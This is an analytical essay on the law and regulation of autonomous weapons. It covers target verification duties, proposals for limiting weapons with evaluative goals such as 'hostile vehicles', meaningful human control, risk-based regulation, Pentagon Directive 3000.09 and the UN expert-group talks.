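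Suppose satellites find 400 vehicles. Analysts discard 300 as unimportant and another 50 because the intelligence is weak. Lawyers reject 10 of the remaining 50, and the commander approves 15 of the other 40. When the aircraft arrive, a school bus stands where one of the 15 had been, so the crews attack the other 14. No single person chose those 14 from the 400. When a target appears unexpectedly, armies carry out the same kinds of check in minutes, with less paperwork.

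An autonomous weapon usually takes over the last part of this process. People choose a category of target within a region, and the machine picks an individual target from that category. We therefore need to know which checks each of them made, not just whether a human or a machine selected the target.

### Four elements of the duty

Sari divides the duty of target verification into four elements. They are easiest to see in an ordinary attack with a crewed aircraft:

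1. **Gathering information.** A camera and a radio intercept suggest that there is a rocket launcher in an orchard.
2. **Assessing its reliability.** An analyst checks how old the picture is and whether the enemy has been building decoys.
3. **Legal characterisation.** A lawyer concludes that the launcher is a military objective and that no other rule forbids attacking it.
4. **Individuation.** The pilot confirms that the vehicle in her sights is that launcher, and not the farmer's lorry beside it.

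The attacker fulfils the duty only after completing all four. In a planned NATO attack, this happens at the final identification, even if a lawyer approved the target weeks earlier.

Sari then works out who performs each element in two simplified configurations modelled on Israeli weapons. The first is based on the Harpy, which hunts radars. The second is based on the Spice-250, a guided bomb with software that recognises targets in camera images. A pilot normally assigns a target to each Spice bomb, but Sari imagines sending such a weapon to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown. The weapon would classify the objects it finds, rank them if there are several, and track the chosen one until it strikes.

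| Element | Harpy configuration | Spice configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the signature library; the weapon detects signals | People prepare the target profiles; the weapon searches with its camera |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required certainty; the weapon checks how well a signal matches | People set the required certainty; the weapon checks how well an object matches learned features |
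| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the weapon revises its own profiles |
| Individuation | The weapon, just before it strikes | The weapon, which must also keep track of the object until it strikes |

The Harpy's share is modest because it recognises a hostile radar by its signal, the feature that defines the category. It also attacks as soon as it confirms a match, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. The Spice configuration relies on learned proxies, such as the outline of a gun barrel, so its reliability depends on how closely those proxies track the legally relevant property. It also has more time to make a mistake. For example, if a gun drives behind a barn, the weapon might follow a tractor that comes out on the other side. Sari thinks that if the weapon also adjusts its profiles as it learns, it becomes harder to distinguish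 applying people's legal characterisation from making a new one.

In both of Sari's configurations, people decide before launch what makes something a lawful target. The order to destroy threats to the convoy leaves this legal characterisation to the weapon, along with the individuation. An evaluative goal therefore gives the weapon the one element that even Sari's more autonomous configuration leaves mostly to people.

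### Whether a commander can finish the check at launch

Sari concludes that a commander cannot fully meet the duty when activating an autonomous weapon. The commander can determine the legal status of a category of targets, but cannot identify an individual target that the weapon has not yet found. Judgements about proportionality must also wait, because the expected civilian harm depends on where the target is and who is near it.

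Sari describes three ways to deal with what remains. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person who makes the judgement, which slows the attack. It can make the judgement itself, although nearly everyone agrees that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk of collateral harm, which requires less capable technology but makes the weapon much less useful.

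The ICRC starts instead from the principle that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Since nobody intervenes after activation, people must make them beforehand. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins when somebody activates the weapon, much as certain rules on attacks apply from the moment a soldier lays a mine. The commander must make sure that any strike the weapon could make while active would be lawful, whatever triggers it and wherever in the area it occurs.

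Sari reads this as a demand for full verification before launch. He argues that if only people may make the legal determinations, and they cannot identify each specific target before launch, then nobody can ever use an autonomous weapon lawfully. Since the ICRC accepts that some uses are lawful, he concludes that it should give up the claim that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine.

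Some weapons avoid this dilemma. A commander who knows that only enemy radars can trigger a weapon in a certain stretch of desert has checked every possible target without knowing which one the weapon will strike. Sari could reply that someone must still connect this knowledge to the object under attack. But if the commander's knowledge covers everything that could trigger the weapon, it is hard to see how that step would add protection. Commanders rarely know so much, which is why the ICRC insists on small areas, short missions and few kinds of target.

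An evaluative goal makes this option available in far fewer situations. A commander who doesn't know what the weapon treats as a threat can be sure its targets are lawful only where it would be lawful to attack everyone and everything the weapon could attack.

The two positions are also closer than the dilemma makes them seem, because the ICRC does not think the commander's duties end at launch. It says advance instructions are not sufficient precautions on their own, and Sari quotes this passage to support his own view. The ICRC also wants users to be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time.

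Sari and the ICRC disagree more sharply about speed. Sari thinks that if people can feasibly verify a target more reliably than the machine, the law requires them to take part, other things being equal. But he would let a sufficiently capable machine perform all four elements if human involvement would sacrifice too much military advantage for too little protection. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 330 metres in the 20 seconds a soldier might take to confirm a target, so the confirmation may come too late to protect the convoy. The ICRC replies in effect that an army can't use the speed of a weapon it chose as an excuse for omitting a precaution. If another weapon would leave time to intervene or to warn civilians, the commander may have to use that one.

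### How an assessment goes out of date

Even a perfect check can go out of date as people move. Suppose a commander confirms that there are no civilians in a circle with a radius of 1 kilometre and launches a weapon to search it. People outside the circle may enter it before the flight ends. If they travel at speed *v* and the flight lasts for time *t*, the commander would have to check a circle of radius 1 + *vt* kilometres, with area π(1 + *vt*)², to rule this out.

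| Length of flight | Area to check if people walk at 5 km/h | Area to check if people drive at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 7 km² | 113 km² |
| 1 hour | 113 km² | about 8,200 km² |
| 2.5 hours | about 570 km² | about 50,000 km² |

The weapon searches only about 3 square kilometres in each case. The longest flight in the table matches a search time that Sari cites for the Harpy, and the last area is larger than Switzerland. The figures are worst cases because people do not all drive straight towards the weapon, and a commander can close roads or put up barriers. They also don't matter much if the weapon attacks only radars and no civilians are likely to be beside one. Still, cutting the flight from an hour to six minutes reduces the area the commander has to check for drivers by almost 99%.

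A target's status can also change while it stays in place. A weapon that recognised a fighter's uniform would match him equally well before and after he surrendered or was too badly wounded to fight. If there is a 1% chance in any minute that one of these happens, the chance that he is still a lawful target is about 90% after ten minutes and about 55% after an hour.

Military manuals already deal with outdated assessments. Sari cites British guidance that commanders must keep reviewing target lists, since an enemy headquarters may stop being a military objective when the unit moves out. Under Norwegian guidance, soldiers who lose sight of a person they plan to attack must identify him again. A radar-hunting weapon can recheck its target by confirming that the signal is still there. A weapon rechecking a threat to the convoy would have to detect that the driver had seen the soldiers and begun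 to brake, and then judge whether he was still a threat.

### The duty to exercise discretion

Some lawyers accept the conclusion that Sari uses against the ICRC. In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful. They regard modern war as a use of executive power by states against individuals, so they think basic principles of administrative law should apply to it, above all the duty to exercise proper discretion. For example, an official deciding whether to demolish a dangerous house should consider that particular house and not just apply a rule that every house with a cracked wall must be demolished. They think an automated system cannot exercise the kind of discretion that the law of armed conflict requires.

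Their earlier working paper, *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014), observes that most wars are now between states and non-state groups, with no clear limits in space or time. The comparison with administration is more natural for these wars than for a battle between two navies on the open sea, where a submarine's crew hardly expect the enemy to consider them as individuals.

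Soldiers also often exercise little discretion. A gunner who fires at coordinates from headquarters doesn't reconsider whether to attack the target, and orders exist largely so that he doesn't have to. Lieblich and Benvenisti could answer that somebody at headquarters did consider it. But with a Harpy, somebody considered only the category of target, as with the homing torpedoes that navies have used for decades. If that is not enough, the torpedoes are unlawful too, and Sari notes that most states do not accept that conclusion. Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument is more persuasive against a weapon with an evaluative goal. If such a weapon kills a herder because its software has classified him as hostile, perhaps nobody at any level decided that people like him should be targets.

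*Programmed to Obey* (2025) makes a related argument that would apply even to weapons that followed the rules better than people do. The law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to. A sniper may decide not to shoot an enemy cook who is hanging out his washing, even though he is a lawful target. An autonomous weapon that verified the cook's status perfectly would kill him. A commander could tell it to spare cooks, but he can't list every occasion on which a soldier might show mercy. The lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky explain that a critic might want an argument of this kind because objections based on compliance cannot rule out that future weapons will comply.

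### Distinction and the command centre

Nathan Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the rule of distinction restricts particular uses of autonomous weapons but does not support a general ban on them. He imagines an enemy command centre in a city, so important that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. It usually contains five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, as well as soldiers. The attacker can either drop a bomb, which would kill everyone inside and might damage the offices next door, or send in an armed drone that recognises uniforms very well and weapons less well. The drone sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to kill three to five of the civilians.

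Wood thinks the attacker may use the drone, and must choose it over the bomb, because the law requires him to minimise civilian harm. One might object that the bomb kills the cleaners incidentally, while the drone aims at them. Wood replies that the drone is not an agent and so cannot attack anybody. The attacker directs it at the command centre, as he would direct the bomb, and a bomb can't tell cleaners from soldiers at all.

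This depends on what counts as an attack. If there is one attack, on the building, the cleaners' deaths are incidental harm and Wood's comparison works. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this, but it counts each selection of a specific person or object as a separate attack. On that view, the drone's user launches an attack on a cleaner every time the drone shoots one. Wood's point about agency may also count against him. If the drone only carries out a process for the attacker, then the attacker has knowingly arranged for it to shoot people who are holding mops. Still, it would be strange to say that the law protects the secretaries better by requiring the bomb.

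Wood also argues that what users must recognise depends on the information they can reasonably obtain. An infantryman clearing a trench can see that an enemy is helplessly wounded, but a pilot flying over it at high speed usually can't, and the law does not require her to. The same would hold for a drone with poor sensors. The ICRC's point about choosing another weapon limits this argument, since an army could otherwise reduce its duties by buying worse sensors.

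Neither argument gives much support to evaluative goals. The attacker can compare the drone with the bomb only because he knows that the drone mistakes mops for rifles and can estimate how many cleaners it will kill. If he had told it to kill everyone hostile in the building and did not know how it classified people as hostile, he could not make that estimate with any confidence. Wood accepts that less predictable weapons will have fewer lawful uses.

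Wood's advice for civil wars, where fighters and civilians may dress alike and carry the same guns, also supports using descriptive goals. He suggests that an autonomous weapon could hold fire until somebody uses a weapon in a way that makes him a lawful target, for instance by aiming it at friendly troops. This rule would miss a lookout or a man directing mortar fire by telephone, and Wood accepts that a cautious program would treat such people as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. Testers could at least film people aiming guns and check how the autonomous weapon responds.

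### What a weapons review can conclude

Lawyers can examine some of these problems before an army buys the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own regulations.

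A weapons reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected uses, perhaps years before a war, while a commander verifying a target has to consider a particular attack. He cannot learn from a favourable review of the Harpy whether there is a school beside the radar. The reviewer can, however, give him conditions to follow, such as a list of places where he must not use the weapon or a limit on how long it may fly.

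According to the ICRC, reviewers can do this only if they can understand, predict and explain how the weapon behaves. It considers a weapon whose output people cannot understand, predict or explain to be indiscriminate by nature, because using it would be like firing blind. Wood would probably first ask where the army intended to use such a weapon. A weapon with a hidden criterion might be acceptable in a minefield that only enemy robots enter, and a review that considers expected uses could approve it only for that use.

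A reviewer who receives a drone whose stated goal is to attack hostile people can reach some conclusions without knowing its criterion for hostility. She can check that its warhead is legal and that it stays inside its permitted area. If it fires at people with their hands up in clear view during a trial, she can reject it. If it passes every trial, she can report how often it agreed with a named panel of experts, and under what conditions. She cannot conclude from those results that it will attack only lawful targets in a district unlike the test range.

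Her approval would also expire quickly if the drone kept learning. The ICRC says that states must review a weapon again when a modification changes its function or effects, including when machine learning changes how it selects targets. An army that retrains its drones every month may therefore need to review them each time. If a drone changes its criterion during a flight, no reviewer can examine the new criterion before the drone fires.

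The reviewer could instead send the drone back and ask its makers which observable facts should make a person a target. They might answer that it should attack only people aiming a weapon at friendly troops. She could then ask how the drone responds to a soldier lowering his rifle to surrender, and have somebody test that case.

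## Proposed limits on goals, targets and conditions of use

A weapons reviewer can refuse to approve a drone that nobody understands, but a reviewer in another country may approve it. Ethicists, campaigners and lawyers have therefore proposed limits that would apply to every army. They disagree about whether the limits should cover the orders a weapon can be given, its target profile, the area and duration of its search, or the approval it needs.

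Suppose an army wants to launch a loitering munition near a town with the order to attack hostile vehicles. The munition has an infrared camera, one warhead and no radio link, and it would search a road for two hours. The enemy has tanks, but its fighters also drive the same kind of pickup trucks as local farmers. The munition's software learned from labelled video which vehicles to treat as hostile, and nobody can read the criterion it uses.

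### Forbidding evaluative outputs

Robbins would object to the order itself, because "hostile" is an evaluative output and he would restrict machines to descriptive ones. *What machines shouldn't do* argues that other attempts to secure human control fall short because they don't first ask whether a machine should produce an output at all. An army should settle that before it asks how people should supervise the machine. A program that labelled vehicles "hostile" would therefore break the rule even if its operator were well trained.

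To comply, the munition's makers would have to replace the output "hostile vehicle" with outputs such as "tank" or "pickup truck with a mounted machine gun". The commander could then foresee that the munition would not target a pickup full of fighters with rifles under the seats. Testers could also check the outputs against agreed answers, because people who disagree about whether a truck is hostile can usually agree about whether it has a machine gun on it.

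A manufacturer could comply in name only by keeping the software that learned from the analysts' "hostile" labels and renaming its output "class 4 vehicle". The new name is not evaluative, but the munition would attack the same vehicles. An inspector would have to ask how people decided which training videos belonged in class 4. If they chose videos of vehicles that seemed hostile to them, the output is still evaluative.

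The rule also permits some terrible weapons. For example, "vehicle with a warm engine" is a descriptive output, but a munition that attacked the first match would quite likely kill a civilian, such as a farmer. A weapon that strikes on its own therefore needs a further rule about which descriptions may trigger an attack.

### Rules for target profiles

The campaign group Article 36 suggested such rules in *Target profiles* (2019). The paper contrasts weapons that apply force to a "where and when", such as artillery shells, with weapons that apply force to a "what", such as mines. A soldier who lays a mine chooses a kind of target, which the mine's designers have to describe in terms a sensor can detect.

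Designers' description of a target never exactly matches what they intend to hit. A common anti-vehicle mine explodes under a load of about 150 kilograms, which its designers use as a proxy for a vehicle. The group cites researchers at Loughborough University who found that a skipping child can easily press down harder than that.

Article 36 recommends banning target profiles that represent people, that can change during use, or that users can't understand well enough to know what will match them. Users would have to know what a profile will match besides the intended target. For example, testers could not try a heat-seeking weapon only on armoured vehicles and then tell a commander that it attacks nothing else. The group also suggests that if a profile matches both military and civilian objects, armies should not use the weapon where the two are mixed.

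The munition fails the proposed limits because nobody knows what its software will match. If the army installs a simple detector of engine heat instead, everybody will understand the target profile, but the munition will still fail near the town because it will match farmers' trucks as well as tanks. The commander can at least work out the risk before launch. If there are 5 tanks and 45 civilian vehicles on the road, and the munition is equally likely to meet any of them first, its single warhead has a 90% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle.

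A strict ban on opaque profiles could rule out some of the more discriminating weapons while allowing cruder ones. A typical profile for an anti-personnel mine, "anything heavier than 10 kilograms", is easy to understand but matches children and large dogs. Software trained to recognise one model of tank may be much better at avoiding tractors, but nobody can list the features it relies on.

Article 36 partly avoids this by requiring commanders to know what will trigger an attack in practice, but not the sensor values behind it. The requirement seems sensible for tanks, because testers can show the software many tractors, bulldozers and lorries and report which ones it mistakes for tanks. It is harder to apply to hostile vehicles, because testers would first have to agree on which matches were mistakes.

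The army could also give the munition a list of things to spare, such as ambulances. The group is wary of this because the law requires objects to be presumed civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, whereas a list protects only what the sensor recognises. Many ambulances are ordinary vans, and their markings may be hard to see. Commanders who trust the list may also send the weapon to places they would otherwise avoid, so the group suggests that they not rely on it when estimating civilian harm. This is a good compromise because even a detector that works half the time will save some ambulances, provided that nobody launches the munition because of it.

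### Banning unpredictable weapons and attacks on people

Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people. It would permit other autonomous weapons under strict limits, including a human supervisor who can stop an attack (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*).

By "unpredictable", the ICRC means that people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain the weapon's effects. Blanchard and colleagues object that this ban would be hard to apply, because no natural line separates predictable weapons from unpredictable ones. Lawmakers often draw lines on a scale, as they do with speed limits, but predictability, unlike speed, has no agreed unit. The munition is one of the easier cases to classify as unpredictable, since its users can't say what it treats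 as hostile. If it instead recognised one model of tank correctly in 97% of trials, lawyers could disagree about whether that was sufficient.

The ban on targeting people would take some of the hardest target judgements away from machines. Nobody would have to predict whether a weapon would recognise a surrendering soldier, or decide which test cases count as direct participation in hostilities. Article 36 also argues that it is morally wrong for a weapon to reduce people, soldiers as well as civilians, to data points and kill them for matching a pattern. If states won't accept a full ban, the group wants them at least to forbid profiles based on age, race or gender, including any that software learns unintentionally from biased training data.

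This ban wouldn't prohibit the munition, because it targets vehicles, although almost every vehicle it hits will have somebody inside. The ban could also lead to more deaths. In Nathan Wood's example of the command centre, the drone that recognises uniforms kills fewer cleaners than the bomb, but under the ban the attacker would have to use the bomb. Supporters could reply that commanders rarely face such a clear choice, and that a simple prohibition is easier to enforce than one with exceptions.

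### Limits on place, time and number of strikes

An army can make the conditions of use more like those of the tests by limiting where and when a weapon operates. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to tell tanks from cars, but can't tell them from bulldozers. A commander can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are probably at home but enemy tanks may still be out. The commander can also set it to switch off after an hour. Wood compares this to using a grenade, which can't discriminate at all, so a soldier has to consider who may be in a building before throwing one in.

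Existing treaty rules on certain landmines similarly require armies to fence and mark the mined area and have soldiers watch it, so that civilians stay out. Article 36 points out that fences fall into disrepair and guards may have to flee, and that such rules may shift the burden of keeping away onto civilians.

Limiting the number of strikes reduces the damage from a wrong prediction. If 5% of attacks are wrongful and the mistakes are independent, a munition with one warhead has a 5% chance of a wrongful attack, while a drone that strikes ten times has about a 40% chance of at least one. The group wants commanders to control the number of strikes and understand how powerful each one is, but it suspects that any fixed limit in a treaty would be arbitrary.

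The army could send the munition to a road 15 kilometres from the town, close that road to traffic, and cut the flight from two hours to fifteen minutes. These limits would help a great deal, but a loitering munition is useful mainly when the army doesn't know where the enemy is, and each limit makes the munition less likely to find the enemy. The commander's assumptions may also be wrong. He may launch at night because he expects farmers to be asleep, without knowing that families are using the darkness to flee.

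Even on the closed road, the commander gains little from the word "hostile". If every vehicle that might appear is a lawful target, he could set the munition to attack "vehicles". If some might be civilian, he doesn't know how the software will apply the word.

### Levels of human control

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep enough knowledge of, and influence over, an attack to be answerable for it. Article 36 introduced the phrase, and Amoroso and Tamburrini try to give it definite content. They think that human controllers should catch mistakes before a weapon kills civilians, that somebody should be criminally responsible if it commits what would otherwise be a war crime, and that only moral agents should make decisions about human lives. They distinguish five levels of control, slightly modifying a list by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

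1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses one.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks a target, but a supervisor can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks a target without further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions based on what the weapon does, where it operates and how it works. Level 4 might be acceptable for a system that only shoots down missiles. Level 3 might be enough if people had chosen the targets in advance, or if the weapon operated in a desert or on the high seas with no civilians present. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making would all be reasons for stricter control. Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid level 5 unless the weapon's area and time of operation were so limited that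 one could still trace each choice of target to a person.

The munition has almost every feature that worries Amoroso and Tamburrini. It is an offensive loitering weapon, its software is trained, its targets have people in them, nobody has selected those targets beforehand, and civilians are nearby. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to choose each vehicle, so the army would have to add a radio link. The commander would then have less need to predict what the software treats as hostile, because the software could highlight a farmer's truck but not attack it. However, the operator sees only what the camera shows and may trust the software too much. The two therefore want the software to show the reasons for its suggestions, and crews to learn where it tends to fail.

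Wood argues that some versions of meaningful human control amount to bans on autonomous weapons. If people must directly control every attack, no weapon may operate alone, not even missile defences that have to react faster than a person can. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for missile defence partly answers this objection, but their proposal still comes close to banning attack weapons that select their own targets. They would not exempt even Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, when it searches for targets inside a box its operator has drawn on a map, though they admit this case is borderline. They point out that an early version, which could only work in this way, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let people select the target with a laser.

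Wood thinks people can exercise enough control before launch. He compares an autonomous weapon to a thermostat, which adjusts the heating all day while the person who set it still controls the temperature. He also borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define a weapon's rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks people need to control the policy loop.

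This is persuasive for a weapon that looks for tanks, but hostility has no setting comparable to a thermostat's degrees. When the commander orders the munition to attack hostile vehicles, the software contains part of the policy, which he has neither set nor read. By Wood's standard, he lacks control until somebody specifies what the munition should look for.

Another complaint is that "meaningful human control" is vague. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note in *Meaningful Human Command* that people still don't agree on what it means, and that the United Nations expert group now speaks of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They also think "meaningful human control" implies micromanagement, and prefer meaningful human *command*, based on a style of leadership in which officers state a purpose and trust their subordinates to choose the means.

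A purpose such as "keep the road safe for our convoys" is an evaluative goal. A lieutenant who receives this order can ask what the commander meant, and years of shared training will help her guess. If a weapon receives the same order, the commander has to work out what its software counts as a danger. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that machines can meet several principles of this style of command, in which orders state a purpose, only in some contexts.

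### Certifying targets and weapons

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. Its author, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, doubts that people have much meaningful control when they make decisions under stress and with little time. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation found that 130 human errors contributed to the accident.

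Under this proposal, a senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate and specify under what conditions. Engineers would then have to prove in rigorous tests that the weapon can identify such targets and respond to changing events better than people would in similar circumstances. The author thinks a Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for buildings and other static, well-mapped targets. Manufacturers would also lose their US protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

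Under this proposal, an army could not use a weapon until somebody had proved how well it identifies targets. Nobody knows how to produce that proof. The author admits that engineers can't predict when an image-recognition program will make a mistake, and gives the example of a program that misidentifies vehicles in unusual positions. A bus lying on its side is rare in traffic but ordinary on a battlefield. Recognition software has improved since 2019, but no test can cover every such scene.

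The munition poses a problem even before testing because "hostile vehicles" gives an official no definite target to certify. She can certify a warehouse or a model of tank, but certifying "hostile vehicles" would mean approving judgements that the software has not yet made.

Senior officials can also certify the wrong target. In 1999 the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse, but planners relied on faulty maps and reviewers missed the error. Technology and Society uses this case to argue that accountability is at least clear when people choose a fixed target in advance. That is true, and knowing whom to blame would help the victims' families, but better certification of the bomb would not have saved the journalists because the mistake was in locating the target.

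### Regulation according to risk

Blanchard and colleagues would not permit or forbid a weapon because of a single property. They would estimate how risky it is in a particular context, with a method that they adapt from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change:

1. **List what affects the risk.** This includes the hazard (such as the size of the warhead), who or what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what safeguards there are. Near the town, people who can't afford to leave are especially vulnerable, and a remote shutdown would be a safeguard.
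2. **Consider how these factors combine with outside pressures.** For example, politicians may rush a weapon into service before the tests are finished. Regulation can also create risks, such as the loss of a weapon that would have spared civilians.
3. **Rate the risk.** Analysts estimate the severity and likelihood of harm, and look up the combination in a table that rates it as negligible, low, high or extreme.
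4. **Adjust for the quality of the evidence.** If the data are poor or experts disagree, analysts treat the harm as more likely.
5. **Weigh the risk against the benefit.** The regulators then forbid the weapon, permit it under conditions, or permit it broadly.

Suppose analysts estimate that the munition has a 15% chance of causing serious harm to civilians. In Blanchard and colleagues' illustrative table, serious harm with a likelihood below 20% counts as negligible. But the evidence for the 15% is weak, because nobody has tested the munition near this town and experts may disagree about which vehicles are hostile. The analysts therefore treat the likelihood as 20% to 40%, which raises the rating to high. This method makes evaluative goals harder to approve but does not ban them.

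The rating also depends on the period the analysts consider. If each flight independently has a 15% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one of ten flights does is about 80%, which the table rates as extreme. A manufacturer would probably prefer to calculate the risk per flight, but the people in the town care about the risk over the whole war. Regulators would have to set a common period before they could compare two weapons.

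For the final step, Blanchard and colleagues suggest a formula by the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

*W* = (*I* × *w*₁) / (*C* × *w*₂)

Here *I* is how badly the weapon would interfere with a principle such as distinction, and *C* is how important the military benefit is in this situation. *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the general importance the community gives to the principle and to the benefit. A high *W* favours protecting the principle. If *I* is 4, *C* is 2, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are equal, *W* is 2, which counts against the munition. If a general persuades the regulators to raise *C* to 8, *W* falls to 0.5.

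The formula makes the disagreement visible but doesn't determine the right score. Blanchard and colleagues decline to suggest numbers, partly because people might see them as arbitrary. They want a forum representing armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to decide how much risk is acceptable, but admit that it is difficult to define a global community for this purpose. This seems to be the method's most serious weakness. People would at least make the value judgement openly and before launch, but the townspeople might not be represented in the forum, and an army at war has reason to exaggerate the benefit of its weapons.

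### Three versions of the munition

Suppose the army responds to these objections by considering three versions of the munition, all without a radio link. The original attacks hostile vehicles near the town for two hours. The second attacks any vehicle with a warm engine in the same area for the same time. The third attacks one model of enemy tank, which its software recognises well in tests, on the closed road for fifteen minutes. The table applies each proposal to these imaginary weapons, since nobody has published verdicts on them.

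| Proposal | Hostile vehicles near the town | Warm engines near the town | One model of tank on a closed road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evaluative outputs | Forbidden | Complies | Complies |
| Rules for target profiles | Forbidden, because nobody understands the profile | Forbidden, because civilian traffic matches too | Allowed if the commander knows what else will match |
| The ICRC's recommended rules | Forbidden as unpredictable | Forbidden by the limits on targets and places | Allowed only if a supervisor can stop it |
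| Five levels of control | A person must choose each vehicle | A person must choose each vehicle | A person must choose, or at least approve, each tank |
| Control before launch | Unacceptable until somebody specifies the targets | Unacceptable near farmers' trucks | Acceptable |
| Certification | No definite target to certify | Fails, because people can tell tanks from trucks | Allowed if it does better than people in tests |
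| Risk-based regulation | High risk, though a large benefit might justify it | High or extreme risk | Probably allowed with safeguards |

The original version does badly under every proposal, but the remedies differ. Robbins would change its outputs, Amoroso and Tamburrini would add an operator, and Blanchard and colleagues might accept better evidence and more safeguards. The version that attacks warm engines complies only with the ban on evaluative outputs, so the ban is not enough on its own.

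Wood disagrees most sharply with Amoroso and Tamburrini about the tank hunter. Wood would let the army launch it because people have fixed the type of target, the place and the time. Amoroso and Tamburrini would want a person to look at each tank. That person might notice a crew climbing out to surrender, which software that recognises only tanks would miss. But if enemy jamming cut the radio link, the munition would have to hold fire.

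They would also disagree about an improved version of the original munition. Suppose that, in realistic trials, its software agreed with several independent expert panels about which vehicles were hostile more often than trained soldiers did. According to Technology and Society's proposal, armies would be obliged to use autonomous targeting if it proved superior to human targeting. Under risk-based regulation, stronger evidence would lower the munition's rating. Robbins would still forbid it, because the software would be deciding what makes a vehicle hostile.

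## National policy and the United Nations negotiations

The texts from the Pentagon and the states negotiating in Geneva concern how much a weapon may do without a person and what people must know before they use it. Robbins would forbid evaluative outputs as such, but neither the Pentagon nor these states would. An evaluative goal matters under their rules only if it makes one of their requirements hard to meet.

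### The Pentagon's directive

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", but the directive sets no minimum level and does not require a person to approve each attack. An officer who switches on a Phalanx gun when missiles threaten the ship may have exercised enough judgement. Using a munition that searches a road near a town would presumably require more, but the officials who review the weapon have to decide how much.

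The directive is more specific about testing, which must include verification, validation and realistic trials. A weapon must finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or get further input from an operator. After a software change, testers must check that the safety features still work. Testers can check the convoy weapon's time, area and safety features, but they can't establish that it will "function as anticipated" until somebody says which trucks it should attack.

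Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries of defense review a weapon before formal development begins, and a similar group reviews it again before it enters service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks by missiles and other objects. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal one, if there is an urgent military need.

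The defensive exemption favours targets that are easy to describe, since it covers weapons that select objects but not weapons that select people. Otherwise the directive regulates autonomy in general. The same officials would review the radar weapon and the convoy weapon. They might well reject the convoy weapon because nobody could say what it would attack, but no rule requires them to reject a goal for being evaluative.

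### Fewer testers and a new targeting doctrine

These reviews depend on people who can tell whether a trial was realistic. In May 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office that oversees operational testing of major weapons to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. The armed services still run the trials, but the order left fewer outsiders to question them.

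Outsiders have more to question when a weapon's goal is evaluative, because they also have to find out who decided the correct answers for the trials and which kinds of people the trials left out.

The directive may also have changed, because the president's 90-day deadline for the defense secretary to update it passed on 3 September 2026. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A clearer definition would settle which weapons go to senior review, but reviewers would still need a way to handle a goal they can't score.

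The Pentagon has already revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to attack. Officials approved the new version in April 2026 but did not publish it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine envisions a move from current systems, in which a person initiates an action, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. These changes would move targeting to the fourth of Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels of control, where software attacks unless a supervisor stops it, and perhaps to the fifth.

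A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, because its new chapter is about the future. The doctrine says that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but, NDTV reports, does not supply them. Such guidelines could say whether a machine may decide who is hostile. For now, the doctrine distinguishes systems by whether a person or the AI acts first, which again concerns autonomy and not the system's goal.

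### The expert group in Geneva

The United Nations talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2016 they set up a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

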